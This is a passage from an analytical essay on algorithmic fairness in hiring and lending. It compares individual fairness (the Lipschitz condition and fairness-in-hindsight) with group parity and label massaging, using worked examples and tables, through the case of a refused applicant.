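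Both passages are about dividing goods among people who have claims to them at the same time. Comparison (a) is between Plato and people who succeeded years earlier, so it needs the extra assumption that the employer is still giving out the same thing for the same purpose.

### Is the principle empty?

Peter Westen, an American law professor, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing to the rules people already have. Deciding whether two people are alike requires a rule for what each should receive, and once everyone has received what the rule gives them, treating them equally requires nothing more. Suppose an employer's rule is to hire everyone who passes a test, but it hires only one of two people who passed. The other can object that he passed, without mentioning the person who was hired.

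Other law professors soon replied. Erwin Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), argued that the principle creates a presumption of equal treatment, so whoever treats people differently has to justify it. Kent Greenawalt, in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality?* (1983), argued that a comparison with how others are treated can give a reason that the underlying rule does not. This is clearest when a rule allows a range of outcomes. If a judge may set a fine anywhere between 100 and 500 dollars, someone fined 500 has no complaint under the rule alone, but he does if the judge fined another person 100 for the same offence in the same circumstances.

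Plato needs these replies because old hiring records show what the employer did but usually contain no rule about what each applicant was owed. If Westen is right, Plato has to prove that he deserved the job, which he may be unable to do. If Chemerinsky is right, he can point to the similar people in S who succeeded, and the employer then has to justify its decision. The presumption only gets him an explanation, though, and doesn't help anyone decide whether that explanation is good enough.

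In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the constant principle "treat like cases alike" from the standard for deciding when cases are alike, which varies with the purpose. He compared this with the word "tall". A tall child may be the same height as a short man, because the standard of tallness differs for children and adults.

Hart also thought that when a court applies a law, the law itself largely determines which resemblances count, but someone who criticises the law has to find a standard elsewhere. Similarly, Plato can appeal to the employer's old practice while the employer keeps to it. Once the employer has deliberately changed that practice to close a parity gap, Plato has to argue that the new one is unjust.

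### Who sets the similarity metric

Dwork and colleagues' similarity metric expresses Hart's varying standard in numbers. Someone has to choose the metric, and the researchers did not want to leave that choice to the organisation making the decisions. In their main example, an advertising network holds data about visitors to a website, and a credit card company uses the data to decide which card to offer each visitor. Dwork and colleagues describe their attitude to the company as "fundamental skepticism". If the company controlled the metric, it could classify the customers it wanted to avoid as unlike the ones it wanted.

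They therefore prefer an outside body to set the metric. The company can then pursue its own interests within the limits set by the metric, which leave it a good deal of freedom. For example, two lenders using the same metric for creditworthiness could both treat similar people similarly, even though one might look for people with good credit and the other for people with poor credit.

The metric is supposed to reflect who is truly similar. Where nobody knows this, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation that society can agree on. They want the metric to be open to revision because they expect people to keep improving it. They also point out that many organisations already use metrics of some kind. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine test results with school grades. Publishing these metrics would let a refused applicant see how the organisation compared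 him with others.

Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning could help build a metric, especially for comparing people in the same group. Comparisons across groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field. One approach is to build a metric for the general population, then have experts match each member of the protected group to the people they most resemble. Disputes over relabelling that compare a man with a woman are therefore the hardest to settle with data alone.

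Fleisher (2021) points out in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that averaging many people's judgements about which cases are alike removes random errors but keeps any prejudice they share. If an employer asked its experienced hiring managers which applicants were alike, their answers might restore the bias that relabelling was meant to remove. Fleisher recommends checking a similarity metric based on such judgements with a group measure, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

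### Adjusting the metric

Dwork and colleagues also allow a metric that takes group membership into account. They mention colleges that add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. One argument for this is that a raw score may not reflect potential that a student had no chance to develop. The strongest students in a disadvantaged group may then have more in common with the strongest students elsewhere than with those who got the same score. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing the distances between groups but keeping the distances within each group the same, except perhaps for a change of scale.

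In an example from Binns, a college concludes that hardship lowers SAT scores in one group by an average of 100 points, so it treats a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from the other. The table shows how this affects three pairs of applicants.

| Pair of applicants | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group, 1500; advantaged group, 1600 | 100 | 0 |
| Protected group, 1500; advantaged group, 1500 | 0 | 100 |
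| Advantaged group, 1500; advantaged group, 1600 | 100 | 100 |

Under the raw metric, the first pair are unlike and the second pair are alike. The adjusted metric reverses this, although the applicants and their scores stay the same. A college that accepts the protected applicant with 1500 and refuses the advantaged applicant with 1500 therefore breaks the rule that like cases be treated alike under the raw metric, but not under the adjusted one.

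A more thorough adjustment compares people by their rank within their own group. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, call this relative similarity. Absolute similarity compares people by their position in the whole population. In their example, a college predicts each applicant's later grades. To reach parity, it pairs the man and the woman at the same percentile of their own sex and gives both the average of their two predictions.

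Suppose the predictions are as follows, on the American scale that runs up to 4.0.

| Applicant | Original prediction | Halfway to parity | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 70th percentile of men | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Woman, 70th percentile of women | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Man, 50th percentile of men | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Woman, 50th percentile of women | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The man at the 50th percentile of men starts 0.2 ahead of the woman at the 70th percentile of women, draws level with her halfway to parity, and is 0.2 behind her at full parity. By absolute similarity, he has lost to someone with a weaker prediction, but by relative similarity she was stronger all along, because she outranks a larger share of women than he does of men.

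Ranking within groups assumes more than adding points does. The 100 points in Binns's example are a checkable estimate of how much hardship lowers a score. If the groups' averages differ by 150 points, adding 100 leaves a gap of 50. Matching percentiles removes the whole gap, whatever caused it. It also makes each person's standing depend on who else applied. If many strong men apply one year, a man whose qualifications haven't changed drops to a lower percentile and is matched with a less qualified woman than before.

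Massaging involves a similar assumption, although its users don't have to write down a metric. After massaging, the three highest-scoring men and the three highest-scoring women in the ten invented records are marked as hired, which is the same result that ranking within each sex would produce. The demoted man and the promoted woman can be compared in at least three ways.

| Basis of comparison | Demoted man | Promoted woman | Result |
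|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker's original score | 69% | 40% | He is ahead |
| Score without the column for sex | 54% | 54% | They are alike |
| Rank within own sex | 4th of 5 | 3rd of 5 | She is ahead |

Only the third comparison supports replacing him with her. The second gives a good reason to treat them alike, but not to put her first. The third also has a weakness, because his rank among the men reflects the ranker's bias against non-natives.

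### Binns on the conflict between the two kinds of fairness

Binns uses adjusted metrics to argue that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. A man and a woman with the same qualifications count as similar only if the metric leaves out their sex, and consistency alone does not justify leaving it out. The justification comes from a view about equality, such as that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. The same view can justify other changes to the metric. Binns suggests that if two students get the same exam score but one took the exam in her second language, she may be the better qualified.

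For Binns, the important question is why the groups differ. Suppose a bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men. It may conclude that unjust conditions caused the difference, such as clerks being more lenient about men's deadlines or more women raising children alone. It could then aim for statistical parity, or use an individual metric that corrects the women's records. If it concludes instead that the difference comes from people's free choices, it could use the raw metric, or a group measure called equal calibration, which requires a given predicted chance of repayment to be equally accurate for men and women. Statistical parity conflicts with the raw metric because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the cause of the difference.

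This usefully corrects how Boswell and Prakash present the problem. Plato cannot treat the original scores as neutral. If he complains that a woman with a lower score got the job, he is assuming that the scores mean the same for both sexes, and the employer may have evidence that they don't. Binns says that refused applicants cannot complain based on raw scores unless they dispute the assumption behind the adjustment. He accepts that men could still object to losing a loan to a "less qualified" woman, even under an individual metric that the bank has adjusted.

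Whether the adjustment can be justified to such a man or only redescribes him depends first on how its size was set. In the SAT example, suppose the evidence supports an adjustment of 40 points but parity requires 100. The college can justify its decision to an applicant who would have lost his place after an adjustment of 40, but not to one who loses it only because of the other 60, since it has called him less qualified in order to reach its target. Massaging is open to this objection because its formula calculates the number of changes from the gap alone, without any estimate of how much of the gap is unjust. Binns allows that the simplest workable assumption may sometimes be that disadvantage explains the whole gap, but an organisation that assumes this should be able to say why.

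The adjustment is also an average, so a protected-group applicant whose parents paid for private tutoring gets the full 100 points, while an advantaged-group applicant who took the test in his second language gets none. The second applicant can accept everything the college believes about the two groups and still say that it has misjudged him. Unlike a formula that uses only group membership, an individual metric can take his circumstances into account if the college has recorded them.

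Even a well-supported adjustment answers only some of the complaints. Suppose a college has two places and four applicants. Two from the advantaged group have scores of 1600 and 1560, and two from the protected group have 1500 and 1400. On raw scores, both places go to the advantaged group. Adding 100 points to the protected applicants' scores raises them to 1600 and 1500, so the applicant whose raw score was 1500 gets a place and the advantaged applicant with 1560 loses his. If he compares himself with her, which is comparison (b), the college can reply that her adjusted score is 40 points higher than his.

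But suppose the college admitted another advantaged-group applicant with 1560 the year before, when it also had two places and an otherwise identical set of applicants. The adjustment changes only comparisons across groups, so the refused applicant is still at distance zero from someone who was admitted, and comparison (a) still holds. The college might reply that the earlier applicant got in only because the college had undervalued the protected group's scores. That may be a good reply, but it is a claim that the earlier decision was mistaken, which no measure of the distance between the two applicants can show.

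Some people might object that adjusting scores by group fails to treat applicants as individuals. Binns replies that individual fairness fails in the same way, because each combination of recorded features works like a very small group. He thinks individual fairness cannot deliver individualised justice, which is what legal writers call the case-by-case assessment in Aristotle's other maxim.

Räz (2023) argues in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that if the recorded features are detailed enough to tell every person apart, a metric can count all people as different and allow a separate decision for each. Individual fairness then becomes a form of individualised justice, but it no longer rules anything out, so a refused applicant could not use it to complain about anyone else's treatment.

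### Objections to individual fairness itself

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. His simplest case is an admissions system that recommends refusing everyone. It treats all applicants alike, but gives those who could have succeeded at college no good reason for their refusal. One could call this a failure of justice or good sense rather than fairness, but Fleisher replies that fairness plausibly includes being able to justify a decision to the person it affects. Räz adds that refusing everyone need not be discrimination, and that few organisations could afford it.

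Relabelling can produce this case on a small scale. After massaging, the group-blind model rejects every new applicant who resembles the thirteen identical applicants, so comparing only these new applicants with one another would show perfect consistency.

Fleisher's second main objection is that the definition is circular. He describes two universities that take race into account. The first trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success accurately, partly because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and they have less access to test preparation. It might count a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can produce a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. To tell the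 acceptable use of race from the unacceptable one, somebody has to make a moral judgement before building the metric.

This is Westen's charge in a new setting, and Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness. He allows that a metric can still collect people's moral judgements and help identify cases that go against them. That may be enough for someone judging a relabelled system, because an employer that has stated what matters for a job can discover that it has departed from its own standard, even if that standard did not come from individual fairness itself.

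His third objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee then learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320. Everyone agrees that 1320 is better than 1300, but the committee still cannot choose, which seems reasonable.

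Fleisher shows that no set of distances can represent these judgements. Suppose Alice is the ideal student. The committee could not choose between Bridget and the original Claire, and it still cannot choose between Bridget and the improved Claire, so both versions of Claire must be as far from Alice as Bridget is. But the improved Claire is better than the original, so she must be closer to Alice, which is a contradiction.

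Aristotle similarly reasoned that if any amount of height could outweigh some amount of virtue, all goods would be commensurable. He denied that such comparisons were possible.

The argument is less damaging to practical use than it first appears. It assumes that an undecided committee must place the two candidates at exactly the same distance from the ideal. A metric that put Bridget and Claire slightly apart to reflect the 20 points would misrepresent the committee's hesitation slightly, but would still require the committee to give them similar chances. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a looser ranking, although he thinks this would place weaker limits on how people are treated.

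He also argues that group measures avoid the problem because they require only each person's group membership. This is true of the parity gap, but massaging also requires a ranker to decide whose labels to change. The ranker turns charity work and science prizes into a single percentage, and a difference of one point is then enough to decide which of two people the procedure demotes. An employer therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing a method that aims only at group fairness.

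### Convenient metrics

Räz uses two extreme metrics to show how much depends on the choice of metric. The first sets the distance between any two people at zero, so everyone must be treated the same. The second sets the distance at one, the maximum, whenever two people differ in any recorded feature. If the records include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a photograph, then everyone is as far as possible from everyone else. Two people's chances of getting a job can never differ by more than one, so every way of making decisions satisfies individual fairness.

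No employer would openly use the second metric, but an employer could come close to it by giving heavy weight to small details. Plato and the earlier applicants in S will differ in the date they applied, the wording of their letters and the streets they live on. The more an employer records, the easier it is to find a difference afterwards. Räz therefore recommends specifying which features may count and the formula for combining them.

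Even a reasonable metric can leave room for manipulation, because individual fairness limits only how far apart similar people's results may be. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 1 and meets this condition. Someone then lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above 0.5. No two people end up further apart than before, so the new scores still meet the condition. But if one group has a much larger share of its members between 0.4 and 0.5, and the groups have equal shares above 0.5, that group's average falls more.

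Another of Räz's manipulations reverses people's order. One applicant's score drops from 0.6 to 0.4, while another's stays at 0.5. They are still 0.1 apart, but the weaker applicant now ranks higher. Scores above 0.6 all fall by 0.2, which keeps the other distances within bounds. Räz concludes that it may be necessary to require that candidates keep their order as well, and that individual and group measures should be used together. Checking the order would also have revealed the small reversal that retraining caused among the women in the ten invented records.

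One way to avoid arguing over features is to compare people only by how suitable they really are. Räz examines a condition that requires the same predictions for two people with the same true chance of being suitable. The condition is little help in judging relabelled data, because past hiring decisions do not show who was truly suitable.

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) propose requirements that any definition of individual fairness should meet. It should compare people, and any breach should leave a finite amount of evidence. It should also have a direction, for example by ranking the possible decisions from worse to better. They want to keep evidence of harm to particular people so that those people can seek a remedy, possibly through the law. They also want to measure how the harm is spread across groups.

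Plato's complaint fits this description well. His evidence could be just two files, his own and that of one person in S, and the complaint has a direction because he was refused and the other person was accepted. He would still need a metric under which the two files match. If the employer had published one before relabelling its records, he could apply it himself.

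## Testing the complaint against formal definitions

Suppose the employer has published a similarity metric under which Plato's file matches that of someone in S. Whether refusing him breaches individual fairness then depends on the exact definition. Dwork and colleagues' version compares people under a single decision rule, while Gupta and Kamble's versions also compare people across time. These definitions give different results for Plato's three comparisons.

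### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues require that, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

- M is the decision rule. It gives each person a chance of each possible outcome, so M(x) might be "70% accept, 30% refuse".
- d(x, y) is the distance between the two people under the similarity metric. It runs from 0, for people who are alike for the purpose, to 1, for people who are as different as possible.
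- D is the distance between the two people's chances. It is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the differences between them.

With only two outcomes, D is simply the difference between the two chances of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Two applicants at distance zero must have exactly the same chance. (Mathematicians call a function "Lipschitz" if there is a fixed limit on how fast it can change.)

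A difference in percentage points can look small when the favourable outcome is rare. An applicant with a 3% chance of a job is two points ahead of one with a 1% chance, but is three times as likely to get it. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a second version of D, based on the ratio between the chances. Under that version, if two people are 0.1 apart, one person's chance of any outcome can be at most about 1.11 times the other's.

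The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a rule may treat similar people, but it doesn't require the rule to treat different people differently. A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies it. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) treats the condition as at most necessary for fairness. Eva also states its inverse, D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y), which requires a rule to treat people who differ differently, and finds it at least as compelling. Together the two conditions come close to Aristotle's full principle.

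### Why the condition is about chances

Most models either accept or refuse each person, so the chance of acceptance is 1 for some people and 0 for everyone else. D is therefore 1 for any pair with different results. Such a model satisfies the condition only if every accepted person is at the maximum distance from every refused person.

This cannot work for features that vary continuously, such as income. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that any yes-or-no rule that accepts some people and refuses others will give different answers to pairs of people who are arbitrarily close together. Allowing their chances of acceptance to differ by ten or a hundred times the distance between them doesn't help, because some closer pair will still break the limit.

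A lottery can satisfy the condition, depending on how the organisation runs it. Suppose a model scores two applicants at 70% and 68%, and the employer wants each applicant's chance of acceptance to equal their score. If it draws one random cut-off between 0 and 100% and accepts everyone who scores above it, the two applicants get different results only when the cut-off falls between their scores, which happens 2% of the time. If it draws a separate cut-off for each applicant, their results differ about 43% of the time. Wu and colleagues show that a single random cut-off preserves individual fairness perfectly, while a published method that works much like separate draws can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for each person. The drawback of a single cut-off is that a low draw accepts nearly everyone and a high one almost nobody.

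Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) modify rules that set a different pass mark for each group. They replace the jump from refusal to acceptance with a probability of acceptance that changes gradually between the groups' pass marks, and they limit how steeply it can change.

Few employers would hire by lottery, and Wu and colleagues concede that a lottery violates another idea of fairness, because the same person could get different answers at different times. But an employer's yes-or-no model will probably breach the condition whether or not anyone has relabelled the data. A breach after relabelling therefore proves little, and the useful test is whether relabelling makes the breach worse.

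To find out, an organisation can calculate how far the difference in treatment between each pair of applicants exceeds the distance between them, using the same applicants and metric for a model trained on the original records and one trained on the altered records. In the example with ten invented records, the new non-native man and a native man with the same degree and job type are at distance zero under a metric that ignores ethnicity. The model trained on the original records scored them at 69% and 93%, an excess of 24 points. After massaging, the scores are 17% and 88%, an excess of 71 points. With a pass mark of 50%, the original model accepts both men, while the retrained one accepts only the native man.

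### When parity and the condition collide

Suppose 80% of group A, the advantaged group, and 40% of group B, the protected group, have a strong record. Everyone else has a weak record. The metric uses only the record, so two people with the same record are at distance zero.

Consider a rule that also uses only the record, accepting a share *s* of strong candidates and a share *w* of weak ones. Its acceptance rates are

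group A: 0.8s + 0.2w

group B: 0.4s + 0.6w

and the parity gap is the difference, 0.4 × (s − w). The gap is zero only if s equals w, so the rule has to ignore the record. It could accept everyone, refuse everyone or hold a lottery in which all candidates have the same chance. Each of these satisfies both parity and the Lipschitz condition, but an employer that wants good staff has no use for them. Xu and Strohmer exclude such solutions from their analysis for this reason.

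Parity and the Lipschitz condition can therefore both be met, but they conflict when the employer also wants to select on merit. Say there are 120 jobs and 100 candidates in each group, of whom 80 are strong in A and 40 in B. The employer could hire all 120 strong candidates, which satisfies the condition as long as strong and weak candidates are at distance 1, but leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups' hiring rates. For parity it must hire 60 from each group. If it takes the best first, it hires 60 of the 80 strong candidates in A, and in B it hires all 40 strong candidates and 20 of the 60 weak ones. Strong candidates then have a 75% chance of being hired in A and a 100% chance in B, while weak candidates have a 0% chance in A and a 33% chance in B. Both differences breach the condition, because the people compared have identical records.

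Massaging would make the training labels match this result. If the old data show every strong candidate as hired and every weak one as refused, the formula gives 0.4 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 20 pairs of changes, so 20 strong members of A become "refused" and 20 weak members of B become "hired". After these changes, 100 of the 120 strong candidates (83%) and 20 of the 80 weak ones (25%) are labelled "hired". But a group-blind model that uses only the record can't reproduce those labels. If it followed the majority, it would still hire all the strong candidates and refuse all the weak ones, leaving the gap at 40 points. If it hired strong candidates with a probability of 83% and weak ones with a probability of 25%, the gap would be 23 points. To get closer to parity, a group-blind model would need other features that can stand in for group membership.

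Xu and Strohmer prove a more general result for numerical predictions such as college grades. Unless the predictions already satisfy parity, the most accurate way to reach it breaks the condition, and so does every best compromise that goes only part of the way. Their method matches men and women at the same percentile. If the original predictions for men are 0.4 higher than for women at every percentile, a man and a woman who both start at 3.2 end up at 3.0 and 3.4. Their starting distance was zero, and no multiple of zero is as large as 0.4. Adding random noise that averages zero doesn't help, because their average predictions stay 0.4 apart.

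Relabelling can still meet a looser condition, which requires only that people who start less than some small amount ε apart finish less than a larger amount δ apart. Xu and Strohmer show that this holds if no prediction moves by more than half of δ − ε. In the grades example each prediction moves by 0.2, so people who start within 0.1 of each other finish within 0.5. But this condition also allows the gap between the man at 3.0 and the woman at 3.4, and a man who loses a place because of that gap may not agree that the college treated them similarly.

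### How large a gap the condition allows

Dwork and colleagues also showed that the largest parity gap a rule can have without breaching the condition equals the Earthmover distance between the two groups. Each group is like a pile of earth spread over the possible records, with more earth where the group has more members. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

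In the example, making group A's pile match B's requires moving 40% of it from "strong" to "weak". If strong and weak records are 0.25 apart, the work is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so no rule that satisfies the condition can have a gap of more than 10 points. An employer reaches that limit if it accepts 70% of strong candidates and 45% of weak ones, which gives acceptance rates of 65% for A and 55% for B. If strong and weak records are 1 apart, the limit is 40 points.

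When two groups have similar records, satisfying the condition brings them close to parity and leaves little gap for relabelling to close. The condition allows a large gap, but doesn't require one, when their records differ a lot.

The theorem can also be used in reverse to judge a relabelled system. If the gap in the old decisions was larger than the Earthmover distance, those decisions must have treated some similar people too differently. Suppose the employer's gap was 40 points, and the published metric puts strong and weak records 0.25 apart. Individual fairness alone then requires cutting the gap to 10 points or less, and a group-fairness argument is needed only to remove the last 10. Plato's complaint is much weaker if the relabelling stopped at 10 points, but the massaging formula always reduces the gap to zero.

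### Parity that is unfair to individuals

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but fail individuals. In the first, the most talented students of a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that recruits equally from both groups but favours economics will pick the wrong members of the minority. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so a group-blind model would not prevent it. In the second, an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring from it later. In the third, an advertiser shows an advertisement to members of a group who are likely to want the product and to equal numbers of outsiders who are not, so the two groups respond at very different rates even though they see it equally.

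Massaging guards against deliberately selecting weak candidates from the protected group, because it promotes the group's highest-scoring members. It can still select the wrong people by mistake if an economics degree indicates different things in different groups but the ranker scores it the same way for everyone.

The same paper explains why giving up on parity may be risky. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all its members have low credit scores. A lender shows one loan offer to people with high scores and a worse one to people with low scores, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If the lender wants to be rid of the minority, it can replace the worse offer with a hostile message and still treat similar people alike. The message drives away almost the whole minority, but the lender keeps most of its other customers because fewer than a fifth of the population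 sees it.

Dwork and colleagues' answer is "fair affirmative action", a method that insists on parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition only between the groups. Within each group the condition still applies in full. They justify relaxing it there partly on the ground that information about distances across groups may be less reliable. The method has two steps:

1. Match each member of the protected group to one or more members of the other group, so that the matches spread evenly over that whole group and the total distance is as small as possible. Similar members must get similar matches.
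2. Find the best rule for the other group that satisfies the condition, and give each protected-group member the average of their matches' chances.

In the hiring example, with strong and weak records at distance 1, the method matches every strong member of B to strong members of A. It splits each weak member's match, with two-thirds going to strong members of A and one-third to weak ones. If the employer accepts 75% of the strong candidates in A and none of the weak, a strong member of B also has a 75% chance, and a weak one has two-thirds of 75%, or 50%. The table compares this rule with the others, and each fills 120 jobs.

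| Rule | Strong, A | Weak, A | Strong, B | Weak, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all the strong | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40 points |
| Same chance for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Best first within each group | 75% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| Fair affirmative action | 75% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 0 |

Strong candidates now have the same chance in both groups, but weak candidates have no chance in A and an even chance in B. The method guarantees that the breach between groups, averaged over the protected group, is no larger than the total distance in step 1, which is 40 points here. The actual breach is 30 points, the same as for taking the best first, so fair affirmative action has moved the unfairness from one set of people to another without reducing it. It also hires 90 strong candidates instead of 100, and strong members of B are no longer certain of a job.

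Its advantage is that it protects similar people in the same group from being treated differently. Massaging does not protect them, as the two men in the ten invented records show.

### Definitions that include the past

The Lipschitz condition ignores the order in which people apply. Gupta and Kamble distinguish a decision rule, which gives a fixed answer for each set of features, from a policy, which can give different answers to the same features at different times. They then define individual fairness for policies in two ways. Let a(t) be the decision for the person who applies at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better for the applicant, and let K be a fixed number. Fairness-across-time requires, for every two people,

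|a(t) − a(r)| ≤ K × d(person t, person r)

Fairness-in-hindsight requires only, for every person r who applied before person t,

a(t) ≥ a(r) − K × d(person t, person r)

Suppose K is 1 and a bank lent an earlier customer 0.8 of the maximum amount. Under either definition, a new customer at distance 0.1 from the earlier one must get at least 0.7. Fairness-across-time also caps the new loan at 0.9, because anything higher would be unfair to the earlier customer. Fairness-in-hindsight has no cap, so its decisions for people with the same features can rise over time but never fall.

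Gupta and Kamble draw one analogy with precedent and another with the way the law often treats a new issue cautiously and becomes more liberal later, as when a legislature decriminalises something. The first analogy is only partial, since a precedent can bind a court to a harsh ruling as well as a lenient one.

The cost of each definition is its regret, meaning how much less a decision-maker earns than if it had known all the facts from the start and used the best rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Neither definition costs anything in the long run if the decision-maker does know the facts, but the two differ when it has to learn them. For example, a bank in a new market might know only its applicants' ages, and not whether the young or the old default more often. Under fairness-across-time, it must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first. If its first guess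 was wrong, the bank repeats the mistake for ever, and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of loans.

Under fairness-in-hindsight, the bank can still start everyone on a small loan, find out who defaults, and then lend more to the customers who turn out to be safe. Gupta and Kamble call this strategy Cautious Fair Exploration and prove that its average regret per loan shrinks towards zero. After T decisions, total regret grows no faster than about T^(M/(M+1)) × log T, where M is larger the less the bank can learn from small loans. If small loans are as informative as large ones, M is zero and total regret grows only like log T. If hardly anyone defaults on a small loan, the bank learns slowly and its regret grows faster. No strategy can do much better in the worst case. In one of their examples, a decision-maker free of the constraint could learn everything from a single bold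 decision, with total regret of at most 1, while under the constraint regret keeps growing.

Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, extended the idea to other kinds of comparison, including those that allow a different gap in each direction. For example, a shop might be barred from charging young customers more than adults but allowed to charge adults up to 5 dollars more. For two groups, and under fairly strong assumptions about costs, they found a strategy whose regret grows about as slowly as the best possible without a fairness constraint. The strategy has to approach the best decision carefully because a decision-maker that overshoots cannot go back.

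Under fairness-in-hindsight, every past acceptance sets a minimum for how an employer must treat similar applicants later. An employer with old hiring records made those decisions without planning to start cautiously, so if its standards used to be generous, it has already set that minimum too high.

### What the definitions imply for Plato

Comparison (a), with similar people who succeeded in the past, does not show a breach of the Lipschitz condition. The condition concerns one rule applied to everyone, and the employer's old practice and new model are two different rules. If the person from S applied again today, the model would reject him too, so it treats him and Plato alike. Binns similarly argues that a model gives identical inputs identical outputs until a retrained model replaces it, whether its designers aimed at group or individual fairness. The story about S alone therefore does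 not support Boswell and Prakash's conclusion that massaging violates individual fairness in its standard sense.

The same facts do breach fairness-in-hindsight. The earlier decision was 1, Plato's is 0, and the distance between the two people is zero, so the formula would require 0 to be at least 1. This assumes that the old decisions and the model's decisions belong to a single policy, which seems reasonable because the same employer is responsible for both.

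The breach is less clear when the past decisions were themselves inconsistent. In the example of the thirteen identical applicants, the employer had hired six of the ten men. Under fairness-in-hindsight, it could not refuse any of these men once it had accepted one, so its decisions complied only if all four refusals came first. In any other order, the employer had broken the rule before it relabelled anything. One could instead read the record as giving each of the ten men a 60% chance. Plato's chance after massaging is zero, which is still 60 percentage points lower.

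For comparison (b), with members of the protected group, the answer depends mainly on whether group membership is an input to the model. If it isn't, the model's treatment of a man and a woman who differ only in sex can never breach the condition. Plato might still have a case when compared with a woman whose record differs from his only in ways irrelevant to the job, or with one who is like him in something that isn't among the model's inputs. Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can apply the condition using data that the model never had.

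If sex is one of the model's inputs, the breach of the Lipschitz condition can be as large as possible. In the thirteen-applicant example, though, the breach was just as large before massaging, which only reverses which of two otherwise identical applicants the model accepts. The size of a breach doesn't depend on which applicant gains, so by the before-and-after test massaging has made this pair no worse. An argument that one direction is worse than the other has to rest on something besides the condition.

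Comparison (c), with people in his own group who are applying now, fits the Lipschitz condition best. Both people face the same rule at the same time, and the gap between the groups can't explain why they are treated differently. It is also the strongest complaint for the non-native man in the ten invented records, because the excess rises from 24 to 71 points. But if another equally accurate model would have accepted Plato and refused a different man, that alone doesn't show a violation, because it compares two rules that may each satisfy the condition.

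### Does fairness-in-hindsight prove too much?

Comparison (a) thus depends on fairness-in-hindsight, which forbids any tightening of standards, even by a bank after a wave of defaults. Gupta and Kamble assume that the value of each decision stays the same over time and leave changing conditions to later work.

Yes-or-no decisions make the rule even stricter. If K is 1, an applicant at distance 0.1 from someone the employer accepted must have at least a 90% chance of acceptance. An employer that can only say yes or no must therefore accept them. It must then accept the next applicant, who may be 0.1 further away, and so on. If enough applicants arrive in the wrong order, the cut-off keeps falling until the employer accepts everyone linked to an earlier accepted applicant by a chain of small differences.

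An employer could not reach parity gradually either. In the earlier example of two groups whose members have strong or weak records, if the employer has always hired every strong candidate and no weak ones, fairness-in-hindsight requires it to keep hiring all the strong ones. It could start to accept some weak members of B, but later weak members of A with the same record could then demand the same chance. In the long run the gap in hiring rates is 0.4 × (1 − w), where w is the share of weak candidates hired, so it reaches zero only when the employer hires everyone. The definition therefore rules out every way of reaching parity with a limited number of jobs, including relabelling that refuses strong candidates.

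There are ways to soften it. Gupta and Kamble allow K to grow with time, so that old decisions count for less. This doesn't loosen the constraint for people at distance zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Salem and colleagues describe constraints from pricing and machine learning that compare each decision only with those in a recent window. An employer could then change its standards after a wait, whether its reason was good or bad. They also describe constraints under which a decision-maker may prefer one person to another only once the evidence makes it sufficiently confident that the preference is justified. That is closer to what Plato wants, which is a reason and not merely a delay.

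Fairness-in-hindsight is more convincing as a presumption than as a prohibition. As a presumption, it identifies the applicants to whom an employer owes an explanation, which is the role Chemerinsky gave to the principle of equality. An employer that is short of vacancies can explain its decision without discussing the earlier cases, but one that has relabelled its records has to discuss them. If the man in S got his job because the employer preferred men, treating his success as a minimum would extend that preference to everyone who resembles him, including the women the employer used to refuse.

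## How changed labels affect people through the trained model

An employer that has relabelled its records owes some applicants an explanation, so it has to know whose results changed. It cannot learn this from the list of relabelled cases alone, because the effect of changed labels on decisions depends on the training program. A new applicant who matches a demoted man may still be accepted, and one who resembles nobody who was relabelled may be rejected.

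### From a changed label to a changed decision

A nearest-neighbour model gives each applicant the majority label among the *k* most similar past cases. Suppose *k* is 3 and two of an applicant's three nearest neighbours got the job, so the model accepts him. If massaging demotes one of those two to a rejection, the majority changes and the model rejects him. The effect is local, because a changed label matters only to people who have that case among their *k* nearest.

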